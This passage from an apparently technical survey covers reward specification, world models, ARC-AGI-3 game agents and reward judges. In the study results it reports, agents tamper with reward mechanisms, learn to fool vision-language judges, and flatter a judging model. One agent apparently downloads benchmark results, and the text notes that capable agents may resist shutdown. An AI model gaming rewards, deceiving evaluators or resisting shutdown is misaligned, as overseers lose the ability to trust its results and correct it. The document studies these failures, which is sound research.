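How far this applies to real systems depends on what "most" means. The three-in-four figure treats the four locations symmetrically, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. A hospital might well write a reward that sends the robot to the cupboard every evening. The figure therefore depends on an assumption about which rewards are likely, and that assumption doesn't come from the model.

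Even where the tendency toward shared subgoals is strong, it only concerns means. A robot that keeps its battery charged to deliver medicine and one that keeps it charged to knock over carts look the same while they are charging. Shared subgoals are a reason to be careful with capable agents whose goals are uncertain, since many different goals could lead them to resist being switched off. But a designer can't use them to decide which final goal to choose.

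### Which goals a reward can express

So far a single number, $c$, has represented the hospital's objective. The *reward hypothesis* holds that maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward can, in principle, capture anything people mean by goals and purposes.

Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect may involve chance. Given four assumptions about how to interpret the hypothesis, they prove that a reward depending only on the current step can represent the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility:

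- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if the first prospect is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
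- Independence: giving two prospects the same chance of being replaced by a third doesn't change which is better.

The fifth axiom, which concerns time, ensures that the value of a sequence is a sum of rewards, discounted if necessary. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that without such an axiom, a second signal may be needed to multiply the value of everything that comes later. A hospital might need this second signal if it held that the speed of the remaining deliveries matters only half as much after a serious accident.

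Each axiom excludes goals that some people hold. A hospital that refuses any risk of injuring a patient, however small the risk and however long the delay, violates continuity, and no finite $c$ describes its policy. A hospital that would rather toss a coin between two equally sick patients than pick one violates independence, at least if the description of each outcome leaves out how the choice was made. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that writing down a reward means rejecting both incomparability and incommensurability. To use a reward, someone who thinks that no amount of saved time is comparable to a loss of privacy has to give up that view, or at least act as if they had.

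Some goals also can't be expressed as a reward because the state leaves out information they depend on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments, no reward based on the current state can express certain tasks. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to pass people either always on the left or always on the right. A reward that makes both rules optimal must make passing on either side optimal in every corridor. Switching sides from one corridor to the next is then optimal too, which the hospital wanted to rule out. Recording in the state which side the robot used first solves the problem.

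The same paper gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct such a reward. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that turns a ranking satisfying the axioms into a reward. These algorithms take the task or the ranking as an input. Where the reward hypothesis holds, some reward will represent a hospital's goal once the hospital has one.

### Models that fit only one reward

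Some models, such as MuZero's, suit only the objective they were trained for. Formally, a model $\hat P$ is *value equivalent* to the real transition function $P$, for a set of value functions $\mathcal V$, if for every state $s$, action $a$ and function $v$ in $\mathcal V$,

$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The two may disagree about what will happen, as long as they agree about how good it will be on average.

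If the hospital counts only minutes, every trip along the fast route is worth −2, whether or not a cart falls over, so a value-equivalent model can leave carts out. If the hospital later decides that $c$ is 100, the planner can't use the new figure, because the model makes no prediction about carts. Training a new reward predictor on the model's latent state won't help if that state contains no information about carts.

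Some omissions are hard to notice until the objective changes. Suppose 4% of fast trips knock over an empty cart and 1% knock over a cart of medicines. While the hospital treats both as a loss of 40 minutes, a model that assigns the full 5% to empty carts is value equivalent to the real corridor and gives the correct average cost of 4 minutes. Then the hospital changes the costs to 10 minutes for an empty cart and 200 for one with medicines. The true average cost of the fast route is now $2 + 0.4 + 2 = 4.4$ minutes, so the robot should take the safe route. The model gives $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$, so the robot takes the fast one. Testing the robot's decisions under the old objective would not have revealed the error, because those decisions were all correct.

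Each additional objective narrows the range of acceptable models. With three possible outcomes, a model that gives the right average under both the old and the new costs must have all three probabilities right. With $N$ possible next states, $N - 1$ sufficiently different value functions are enough to determine every probability. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals must have learned the transition function, while an agent with one narrow goal may need to learn much less.

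An engineer who finds no trace of carts in a compact model could guess that carts did not matter to whoever trained it. The model can therefore seem to contain a goal, but the guess is about the reward used in training. If the hospital later decides that carts matter, it will have to retrain the model as well as change the value of $c$.

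## Experiments in games that state neither rules nor goal

The hospital's robot couldn't choose a route until someone supplied $c$, but a game already has a goal, and a player can try to work it out without being told. Researchers use games with unstated rules and goals to test whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar world behaves and what counts as success in it.

### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, can also click on a cell, and has to discover what each control does and how a level ends. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine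 what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation divides the task into four parts:

- Exploration: taking actions to get information.
- Modeling: turning what happened into a model that predicts what will happen next.
- Goal-setting: identifying which future states to aim for.
- Planning and execution: finding a series of actions that leads there, and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

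The score compares the number of actions an agent uses with the number people needed on their first attempt. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps only games that at least two people complete. The baseline for a level, $h_l$, is the action count of a middling performer among those who finished it, for instance the third best of five. If the agent completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions, it earns $q_l = (h_l/a_l)^2$ for that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels then scores

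$$\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\;\; q_1 + 2q_2 + \dots + k\,q_k\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The first term in the brackets caps the score at 15/21, or 71.4%, for an agent that fails only the last of six levels. Thinking, writing code and running simulations don't count as actions.

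### How Twin plays a game

DreamerV3 needed up to 100 million steps to find a diamond in *Minecraft*. An agent that has only a few hundred moves must learn much faster, and one way is to have a language model write the rules of the game as a program. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) credits this approach to WorldCoder, a 2024 system. Anyone can read such a program, and it can simulate many moves ahead without the gradual drift of a neural network. But the approach suits only nearly deterministic worlds whose rules fit into a reasonable amount of code.

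Twin, released in August 2026, combines GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, with a *harness*, which is the software that gives a language model its tools and controls when it can act. One of the public games, labelled ft09, consists of tiles that change color when clicked. Twin plays it as follows:

1. The harness records every move in a log, as the grid before it, the action, and the grid after it. The program starts out predicting that nothing ever changes. In ft09, the first click showed that it had missed two cells in a bar at the bottom of the screen, which counts the remaining moves.
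2. The language model repairs the program until it reproduces every transition in the log. If $\hat T$ is the program, this means that $\hat T(s,a) = s'$ for every recorded grid $s$, action $a$ and next grid $s'$. The harness allows no further moves until the program passes.
3. The harness searches the program for the shortest series of actions, up to eight, that leads to a state accepted by a *goal test*. This is a second piece of code, which labels a grid as a win or not.
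4. At first the goal test rejects everything, so the search finds no plan. The harness then looks up to 14 moves ahead for reachable states that look like progress, for example because a color has disappeared or a new one has appeared. The language model writes a goal test that describes the most promising state. The test should reject every grid in the log, since none of them was a win.
5. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the predicted one.

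If the level ends, Twin keeps the goal. If the agent reaches the predicted state and the level doesn't end, the harness rules that state out and tries the next candidate. A wrong prediction along the way shows only that the program needs repair, so the proposed goal remains a candidate.

Twin scored 93.3% on the 25 public games, with one run per game. It completed 23 games and 179 of the 183 levels, and it beat the human baseline on 158 of those levels. The same language model in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 61.1% and completed 13 games. Skoutnev and colleagues also report that the language model scored 7.8% without such tools. But the results collected in *Schema*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), show that this figure comes from a harder set of games, and that the model scored 13.3% on the public ones.

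The 93.3% average also looks slightly too high. Twin is given 82.1% and 32.7% on the two games it didn't finish, but the formula limits those scores to 71.4% and 28.6% for the levels it completed. Applying those limits would lower the average to about 92.7%.

### Why goals are harder to check than rules

Every move tests the program's rules, but an agent sees what counts as winning only when it completes a level. Across all 25 games, Twin's agents had 11,557 moves to learn the rules from and 179 wins to learn the goals from, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Skoutnev and colleagues argue that this imbalance explains why the agents learned the rules more reliably than the goals.

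Even for the rules, a program could pass this check by memorizing the log. To test what the programs had learned beyond the log, Skoutnev and colleagues tried over 20,000 combinations of a state the agent had visited and an action it had not taken there. The final programs predicted the whole next grid correctly 70.1% of the time. In one game, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions but predicted only 9.9% of the new ones correctly.

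The first goal that Twin committed to was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed, or 87%. Skoutnev and colleagues describe this as inferring the goal before any reward, which is true within each level. But Twin keeps its program and notes between levels, and on 154 of the 179 levels it had already won at least one level of the same game.

The results were worse on a stricter measure. Before each move, the harness recorded whether the goal test accepted the predicted next grid, which would mean that the move should end the level. The tests accepted 646 predicted grids, and 138 of those moves did end the level. These were 77% of the actual wins, but 79% of the acceptances were false alarms. False alarms can spoil a plan because the search stops at the first state that the goal test accepts.

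Reaching a goal also doesn't show that the goal test is correct. Twin finished the first level of ft09 in four moves, and the goal test then accepted the unsolved starting board of the second level. The test had captured what one finished board looked like rather than what made it a win. The language model rewrote the test to require that every tile match the color specified by a small key in the middle of the board, and the new test rejected the unsolved board. Both tests fitted the only win so far, just as many rewards can fit the same behavior.

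An agent can fail because its goal is wrong even when its rules are mostly right, as seems to have happened to Twin in a game labelled sp80. Twin completed each of the first five levels in fewer than half the actions of the human baseline, then spent 928 actions on the sixth, where the baseline is 152, without completing it. Over the whole run, its program predicted 92.3% of next grids exactly, and Skoutnev and colleagues attribute the failure to the goal rather than the rules. When they later tested the final program on the five completed levels, its goal test accepted a state one key press before the real win, so every plan stopped one press short. Errors in the other 7.7% of predictions could also have contributed to the failure on the sixth level.

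### Whether writing the rules as a program helps

Twin's comparison with Codex can't show how much the program contributes, because it removes the program, the check against the log, the planner and the search for goals all at once. Other studies have tried to separate the effects of these parts.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an earlier agent that also writes a game's rules in Python and checks them against what it has seen. Its prompts include repeated instructions to replace special cases with simpler general rules, because simple rules are more likely to hold in new situations. The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.3% with the older GPT-5.4. *Twin* lists this agent at 14 games and 63.8%, with different scores for individual games, so those figures seem to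 come from another run.

Results for a single game varied a lot. On ft09, the agent scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but only 57.8% with the stronger GPT-5.5. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong model of the game and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives.

In July 2026 he followed this with an ablation study, which tests versions of a system with parts removed. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first only had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program that modeled the game, the third received prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth received tools and instructions for checking it against the log. All four could write and run code at any time, so the study tests the value of maintaining a model as a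 program, not of being able to code.

| Language model and effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program, without the other two additions, lowered the score in three of the four settings. The full combination did best in every setting, beating words alone by 2.3 to 13.1 points, though a better language model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference. The checked version also came with ready-made templates, so its advantage may not be due to checking alone.

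Rodionov then tested updated versions of the first and last agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The agent that used only words scored 96.0%. The one with a checked program scored 98.8% but used more than three times as much computation.

Schema gives the language model tools similar to Twin's but lets it decide when to use them. Schema scored 99.2% on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Zeng and colleagues ran their ablations with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

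| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Describes the rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Cannot check the program against its history | 62.3% |
| Cannot search the program for a plan | 59.2% |
| Does not stop when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The version that didn't stop after a failed prediction did worse than the one with no program. In one level, it assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, kept going for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy. Planning saved actions even when the agent's rules were already right. In another level, the agent without a planner predicted all 252 recorded transitions correctly but took 233 actions to finish, while the complete version took 65.

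Both sets of ablations suggest that a program is most useful when the agent keeps testing it against what happens. Schema, whose program comes with checks and a planner, scored 14 points lower when prose replaced the program. The closest comparison in Rodionov's study is between words and a checked program, and there the program also helped, though usually by less. When the program was unchecked, Rodionov's agent often did as well or better with words.

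There is a larger discrepancy among the agents that don't have to maintain a program. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Codex scored 61.1% in Twin's test and 62.3% in Schema's, but Rodionov's words-only agent, which also runs on Codex, scored 96.0%, higher than Twin itself. Rodionov prompts the agent to keep a written description of the game and, after repeated failures, to look for evidence it may have overlooked. He also allows more actions, with a limit of 1,500 per level, while Twin's limit is twice the human total for the game. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, but together they seem to raise the score about as much as Twin's whole harness does.

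A program can also be the wrong tool. One level of the game sc25 has a hidden countdown. Twin spent 647 actions testing theories on that level without completing it, while Codex completed it and the next level by trial and error.

Explicit, checked programs therefore helped on average in all of these comparisons, but a strong enough language model can do nearly as well on these games without them. The gap also narrowed on DiG-bench, a set of text games that also hide their rules and win conditions. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games, while the model without Schema won 11. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 and the model without it won 19.

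### Public games and verified scores

All the ARC-AGI-3 results for Twin, Schema and Rodionov's agents come from the 25 public games. The foundation also has 110 private games, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. It uses 55 of these, the *semi-private set*, to test models that it can reach only through their developers' servers, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

The ARC Prize Foundation says that public scores are not a valid measure of progress toward general intelligence. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

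Language models may also have seen the public games in training. Skoutnev and colleagues point out that the training data for GPT-5.6 Sol ends in February 2026, a month before the games came out. Rodionov is more cautious, because OpenAI released the model after the games were public. Agents may also look for answers online. In an early version of Rodionov's test, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of results for a public game, and he discarded the results from that version.

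Zeng and colleagues list the scores that the foundation had published for the semi-private set by September 2026. The first row of the table below comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, and the other rows come from their list.

| Language model | Harness | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
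| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

The provider adapter uses features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in memory, so in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Both scores are far above 0.5%, the top score when the games came out. They show that a language model can work out hidden rules and goals in games it has not seen, but they don't show whether writing those rules as a program helps, since neither score comes from Twin, Schema or Rodionov's agents.

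### Inferring a goal and choosing one

Agents in *ARC-AGI-3* infer a goal rather than choose one. A designer wrote the win condition into each game before any agent played it, and the foundation's standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The agent still has to find out what winning consists of. *ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as finding "interesting or desirable future states" without instructions, guided partly by the agent's "own intrinsic drive". This description suggests that the agent chooses its goal, but the paper's conclusion uses the term goal inference.

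Twin can propose, test and discard goals because the game has a correct goal and signals when a level is complete. A hospital setting $c$ gets no such signal, since nothing that happens in the corridor shows that 40 is the right number. Twin's search for goals also starts from its designers' ideas about what progress looks like. It favors states that look new, as do the curiosity rewards that some agents use to explore. This probably works because game designers tend to make progress visible.

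The scoring also gives no credit for choosing a different goal. An agent that worked out how to win ft09, but instead used its moves to turn every tile the same color, would score nothing for that level. A test of how well agents choose goals would need situations where nobody had set the goal in advance, and its designers would have to decide what makes one choice better than another.

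## Experiments on ways to supply an objective

When nothing signals that a goal is right, people have to supply the objective in a form that a program can use. They can give the agent a photograph of the desired result, as V-JEPA 2-AC's users do. They can also write a reward by hand, train one on human comparisons, have a vision-language model judge each attempt, or reward the agent for learning something new. ReQueST, a 2019 method, uses a world model to get people's feedback on behavior that hasn't happened.

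### Hand-written rewards and limits on harm

A hand-written reward can be as simple as +1 for each apple an agent eats. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) describes a standard reinforcement-learning agent that found an easier way to get a high reward. Its simulated arena contained apples and two red blocks, and the distance between the blocks determined the reward it received. The agent barely learned to eat apples. Instead, it pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the episode ended. Once the blocks were apart, eating an apple made no difference to the reward, so the agent could no longer learn that apples mattered.

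The researchers deliberately set this up to represent a machine that can reach the mechanism that delivers its reward. The agent could tamper with the reward signal, even though the rule about apples was sound. The problem in CoastRunners was the rule, because a boat could score well without finishing the race, although the signal worked.

A single reward also forces the designer to express harm in the same units as success, as the hospital must do with $c$. A *constrained* objective keeps the two apart. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

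$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C_t\Big] \le d.$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Suppose the hospital accepts two knocked-over carts per 100 trips. The robot can then take the fast route, with its 5% risk, on 40 of those trips, and its average trip takes 3.2 minutes. Staff must still weigh carts against minutes to set the limit, but they may find it easier to state than $c$.

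Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, apply this idea in an agent called SPOWL. Its world model predicts reward and cost separately. SPOWL also has a safe policy, which it trains by raising a penalty on cost while the policy exceeds a limit. In effect, this training searches for a value of $c$ that enforces the limit. To choose an action, SPOWL does the following:

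1. The safe policy proposes some sequences of three actions, and a random sampler proposes others.
2. The world model estimates the total reward and total cost of each sequence, including what would follow after its end.
3. The planner averages the estimates for the safe policy's own proposals. It keeps only sequences with at least that much reward and at most that much cost.
4. It refines the best of these over several rounds. If no sequence qualifies, it uses the safe policy's proposals.
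5. SPOWL takes the planned action only if it looks at least as rewarding and no more costly than the safe policy's next action.

Suppose the safe policy's proposals average a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.4. A planner that ignores cost would choose a plan with a reward of 14 and a cost of 1.2 over one with a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.3. SPOWL rejects the first plan and keeps the second.

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with TD-MPC2, a similar agent that ignores cost, and with SafeDreamer, a variant of Dreamer that takes safety into account. The table gives the reward and then the cost per episode for three tasks with a simple simulated robot.

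| Task | TD-MPC2 | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Push an object | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
| Press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 |

SPOWL avoided nearly all accidents and gave up only 2% of the reward when the task was to reach goals, but it gave up 70% when the task was to press buttons. Whether avoiding accidents is worth the lost reward depends on how bad the accidents are, which none of the three agents can determine.

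The limit is hard to set. When Latyshev and colleagues gave the planner a fixed limit, low values kept the agent from exploring, so it learned little, and higher values made violations rise steeply. A limit can also be laxer than it seems. If each three-step plan may include up to 1 unit of violation, a 200-step episode can accumulate about 70 units.

The low costs in the table also exclude training. While learning to reach goals, SPOWL incurred an average cost of 0.0133 per step, or about 66,000 over 5 million steps. That is roughly a quarter of TD-MPC2's total, but still far too many accidents for a real robot. A cost signal also covers only the hazards that someone thought to include.

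Hand-written code can also check whether an agent has met a goal stated in words. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent household tasks as sentences, and the simulator's code checked whether the objects ended up in the right state. The agent kept notes on its wrong predictions and on what had worked. With GPT-4.1-mini, it completed 50.8% of tasks in one simulator, compared with 41.6% for a standard agent without the notes. The notes helped the agent reach goals it had no part in setting.

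### Rewards learned from comparisons

People who can't write down a reward can often say which of two attempts they prefer. A *preference model* turns such choices into a reward. If $r(A)$ is the total reward that a network assigns to clip $A$, the model assumes that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

A difference of 1 means people choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then looks for behavior with a high $r$. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which would be hard to describe in code.

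The learned reward is a *proxy* for what people want, and pushing it too far can make the results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every answer would have been expensive, so a large reward model took their place. Smaller models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimized a language model's answers against these smaller proxies. When they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$, the large model's score followed

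$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data and $d$ measures how far the selection moves the answers from their original distribution. The true score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

A fall requires some options that the proxy rates very highly but that are actually bad. With only ordinary random errors in the proxy, further search would become less useful, but the chosen answer would still tend to improve. Suppose the proxy scores ordinary plans correctly, and their values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in a thousand is worth −5 but gets a score of 10. The highest-scoring of 10 plans is worth 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth 1.8. With 1,000 plans the average drops to −2.0,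 because the search finds a bad plan 63% of the time.

A proxy that does well on its test data can still have this problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model can have a low average error on its data while the policy trained on it does badly. As with errors in predicted dynamics, the policy may spend most of its time in situations that are rare in the data. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes more recent reward models for language as still vulnerable to stylistic biases and deliberate reward hacking.

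### Vision-language models as judges

Unlike a physics engine, a video generator stores no coordinates from which to calculate a reward. *WorldGym* (2025) identifies this as a major bottleneck and has GPT-4o judge from sampled frames whether the robot succeeded. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o's answer, 0 or 1, as the training reward. The prompt warns GPT-4o that the video may contain artifacts, which is fair but could also make it more willing to overlook a cup that rises without being touched.

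Even a judge built for robotics makes mistakes that people would easily catch. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. It gave the full score of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air, and only 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* reports that such judges may also score the same recording differently when someone paraphrases the instruction.

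Reinforcement learning makes these errors more serious because the policy can learn to cause them. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised a simulated nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. It had learned to produce scenes that the model misclassified as successful.

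Difficult tasks are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose a policy succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the judge passes 90% of successes and 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge rewards 18 successes and 49 failures, so 73% of the reward goes to failures, and training will encourage whatever those failures have in common.

One remedy is to count an attempt as a success only when the judge is confident. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its judge passed too many failed attempts when asked a plain yes-or-no question, and that requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced these false positives. A stricter judge will also tend to miss more real successes. In the example above, a judge that passed 60% of successes and 1% of failures would reward 12 successes and about 10 failures. Most of the rewarded attempts would then be real successes, but the policy would learn from a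 third fewer successes than before.

A better judge can't help when the video itself shows a success that never happened. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give a failed grasp as an example and argue that a policy trained on such videos has an incentive to exploit the video model's errors. They use three measures against it:

- The video model always has access to the first frame, which keeps the scene from drifting.
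- Many imagined attempts start close to a point where the current policy fails, so the model has fewer steps in which to go wrong.
- After the first round of training, the improved policy collects new recordings, and the researchers use them to update the video model.

The tests used LIBERO, a hand-built simulator, as a stand-in for the real world. Each method received 2,500 recorded attempts per group of ten tasks. The starting policy had learned from very few demonstrations.

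| Method | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO, an earlier method that trains in generated video | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO didn't improve on the long tasks at all, which is consistent with errors building up over a rollout. But WoVR also uses a larger video model, with about 5 billion parameters compared with WMPO's 1.3 billion, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the three measures. For the judge, Jiang and colleagues found that a small image classifier worked about as well as a vision-language model and took much less time.

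Other teams have tried to correct the video model's bias toward success or to rely less on the model. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains its world model on many failures as well as successes, including pairs of similar attempts in which one succeeded and the other failed. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that estimates how likely a rollout is to be hallucinated, and gives suspect rollouts less influence on the policy. This improved results in LIBERO, but the network learns from warning signs its designers chose, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other kinds of error. *WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up to WoVR, reports that very random exploration makes hallucinations worse because it makes the robot's movements less smooth.

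In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a classifier judges success from the world model's latent state. An imagined attempt ends once the classifier is more than 90% confident of success, so the policy can't keep collecting reward after the task is done. The researchers trained no reward model for a second world model, A2World, because they considered A2World too inaccurate to optimize a policy in.

Judges can also distort the training of a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict what an agent will observe next, with a second model judging its predictions. The first model learned to raise its score by praising itself. In response, the developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that check whether a prediction is correct, which praise cannot influence. They also separated the prediction from any surrounding text before scoring it.

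### Curiosity and interestingness

An agent can also get a reward for learning about its environment, which requires neither a judge nor human ratings. The simplest bonus is the model's own prediction error, $-\log_2 p(o_{t+1})$, which is larger for more surprising observations. But random observations stay surprising however much the agent learns. If a screen in the hospital corridor shows heads or tails at random, even a perfect model can only give each a probability of one half, so an agent gets one bit of reward for every step it watches the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

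Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, use disagreement instead of error. Their agent has four networks that predict the next observation, each trained on a different part of the data. If $P_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ and $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the bonus is

$$\delta = \mathcal H\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4} P_i\Big) - \tfrac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathcal H(P_i).$$

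If all four networks give heads and tails equal chances, both terms are one bit and the bonus is zero. If two give heads a probability of 1 and two give tails a probability of 1, the first term is one bit, the second is zero and the bonus is one bit. More data can resolve the disagreement between networks, but not the randomness of the coin. The protection isn't immediate, since networks with little data may disagree about a random screen until they learn that it is random.

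Simulus trains its policy in imagination on a weighted sum of this bonus and the predicted game reward. The bonus rewards disagreement, which a pessimistic planner penalizes, so the agent seeks out situations that such a planner would avoid.

Cohen and colleagues tested Simulus on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps in each, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, its median score was 0.98, compared with 0.49 for DreamerV3. Curiosity was one of several changes, but removing it lowered performance considerably. This was slightly surprising, because an agent with so few steps has little time to explore things that don't affect its score. The researchers ran this ablation on eight of the Atari games, chosen because their results varied significantly, so it may overstate the usual benefit. Curiosity didn't help in every game. In Private Eye, the raw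 scores were 100 for Simulus, 882 for DreamerV3 and 69,571 for the human.

The game's score still defines success in these experiments, and the designers choose how heavily to weight the bonus. A curious agent with no other reward could spend its time learning useless facts, such as the position of every scratch on the floor. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to avoid this by using a language model to pick out interesting tasks, given what the agent can already do. The agent then practises those on which it is still making progress. The language model has learned what people tend to find interesting from text they wrote, so it can rule out endless variations on a dull task. But what people generally find interesting may differ from what a particular user needs, such as a hospital that wants its robot to do a boring task.

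### Asking people about imagined behavior

Disagreement between networks can also be used to choose which questions to ask people. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The method generates behavior in a world model, has a person rate it and learns a reward from the ratings. Some of the behavior is deliberately unsafe, which is acceptable because it happens only in the model.

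Hypothetical cases can help narrow the hospital's uncertainty about $c$. The porters' choices at a 5% risk showed only that $c$ is at least 40, but staff could look at simulated corridors with other risks. If they would still take the safe route at a risk of 3%, $c$ is at least 67, and if they would switch to the fast route at 2%, it is at most 100. The simulator lets the hospital ask about corridors that don't exist without putting real carts at risk. It doesn't determine the answers, and staff at another hospital could choose differently in the same corridors.

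Reddy and colleagues make a similar point with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from one group of people toward another. If one track is usually empty, a person who wants to minimize deaths and a person who refuses to redirect harm will usually give the same ratings. Their ratings differ only in the unusual case where there are people on both tracks and more of them are in the train's path.

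ReQueST has four steps:

1. It trains a world model on recordings of the environment, which can come from random actions or from people acting safely.
2. It searches the model for trajectories that would be informative to rate.
3. A person labels each transition in them as good, unsafe or neutral, and several networks learn to predict the labels. Each category has a fixed reward, so the predicted reward is the average of these, weighted by the predicted probability of each category.
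4. The process repeats until the person is satisfied with what the networks have learned. An agent then plans in the world model using the learned reward.

In the second step, ReQueST looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the world model, $J$ measures how useful a rating would be, and $\lambda$ determines how realistic the trajectory has to be. There are four versions of $J$, and each round uses all of them:

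- One favors trajectories on which the reward networks disagree.
- One favors the highest predicted reward. If the networks have mistaken bad behavior for good, this tends to bring it up before a real agent acts on it.
- One favors the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behavior.
- One favors trajectories unlike those already rated.

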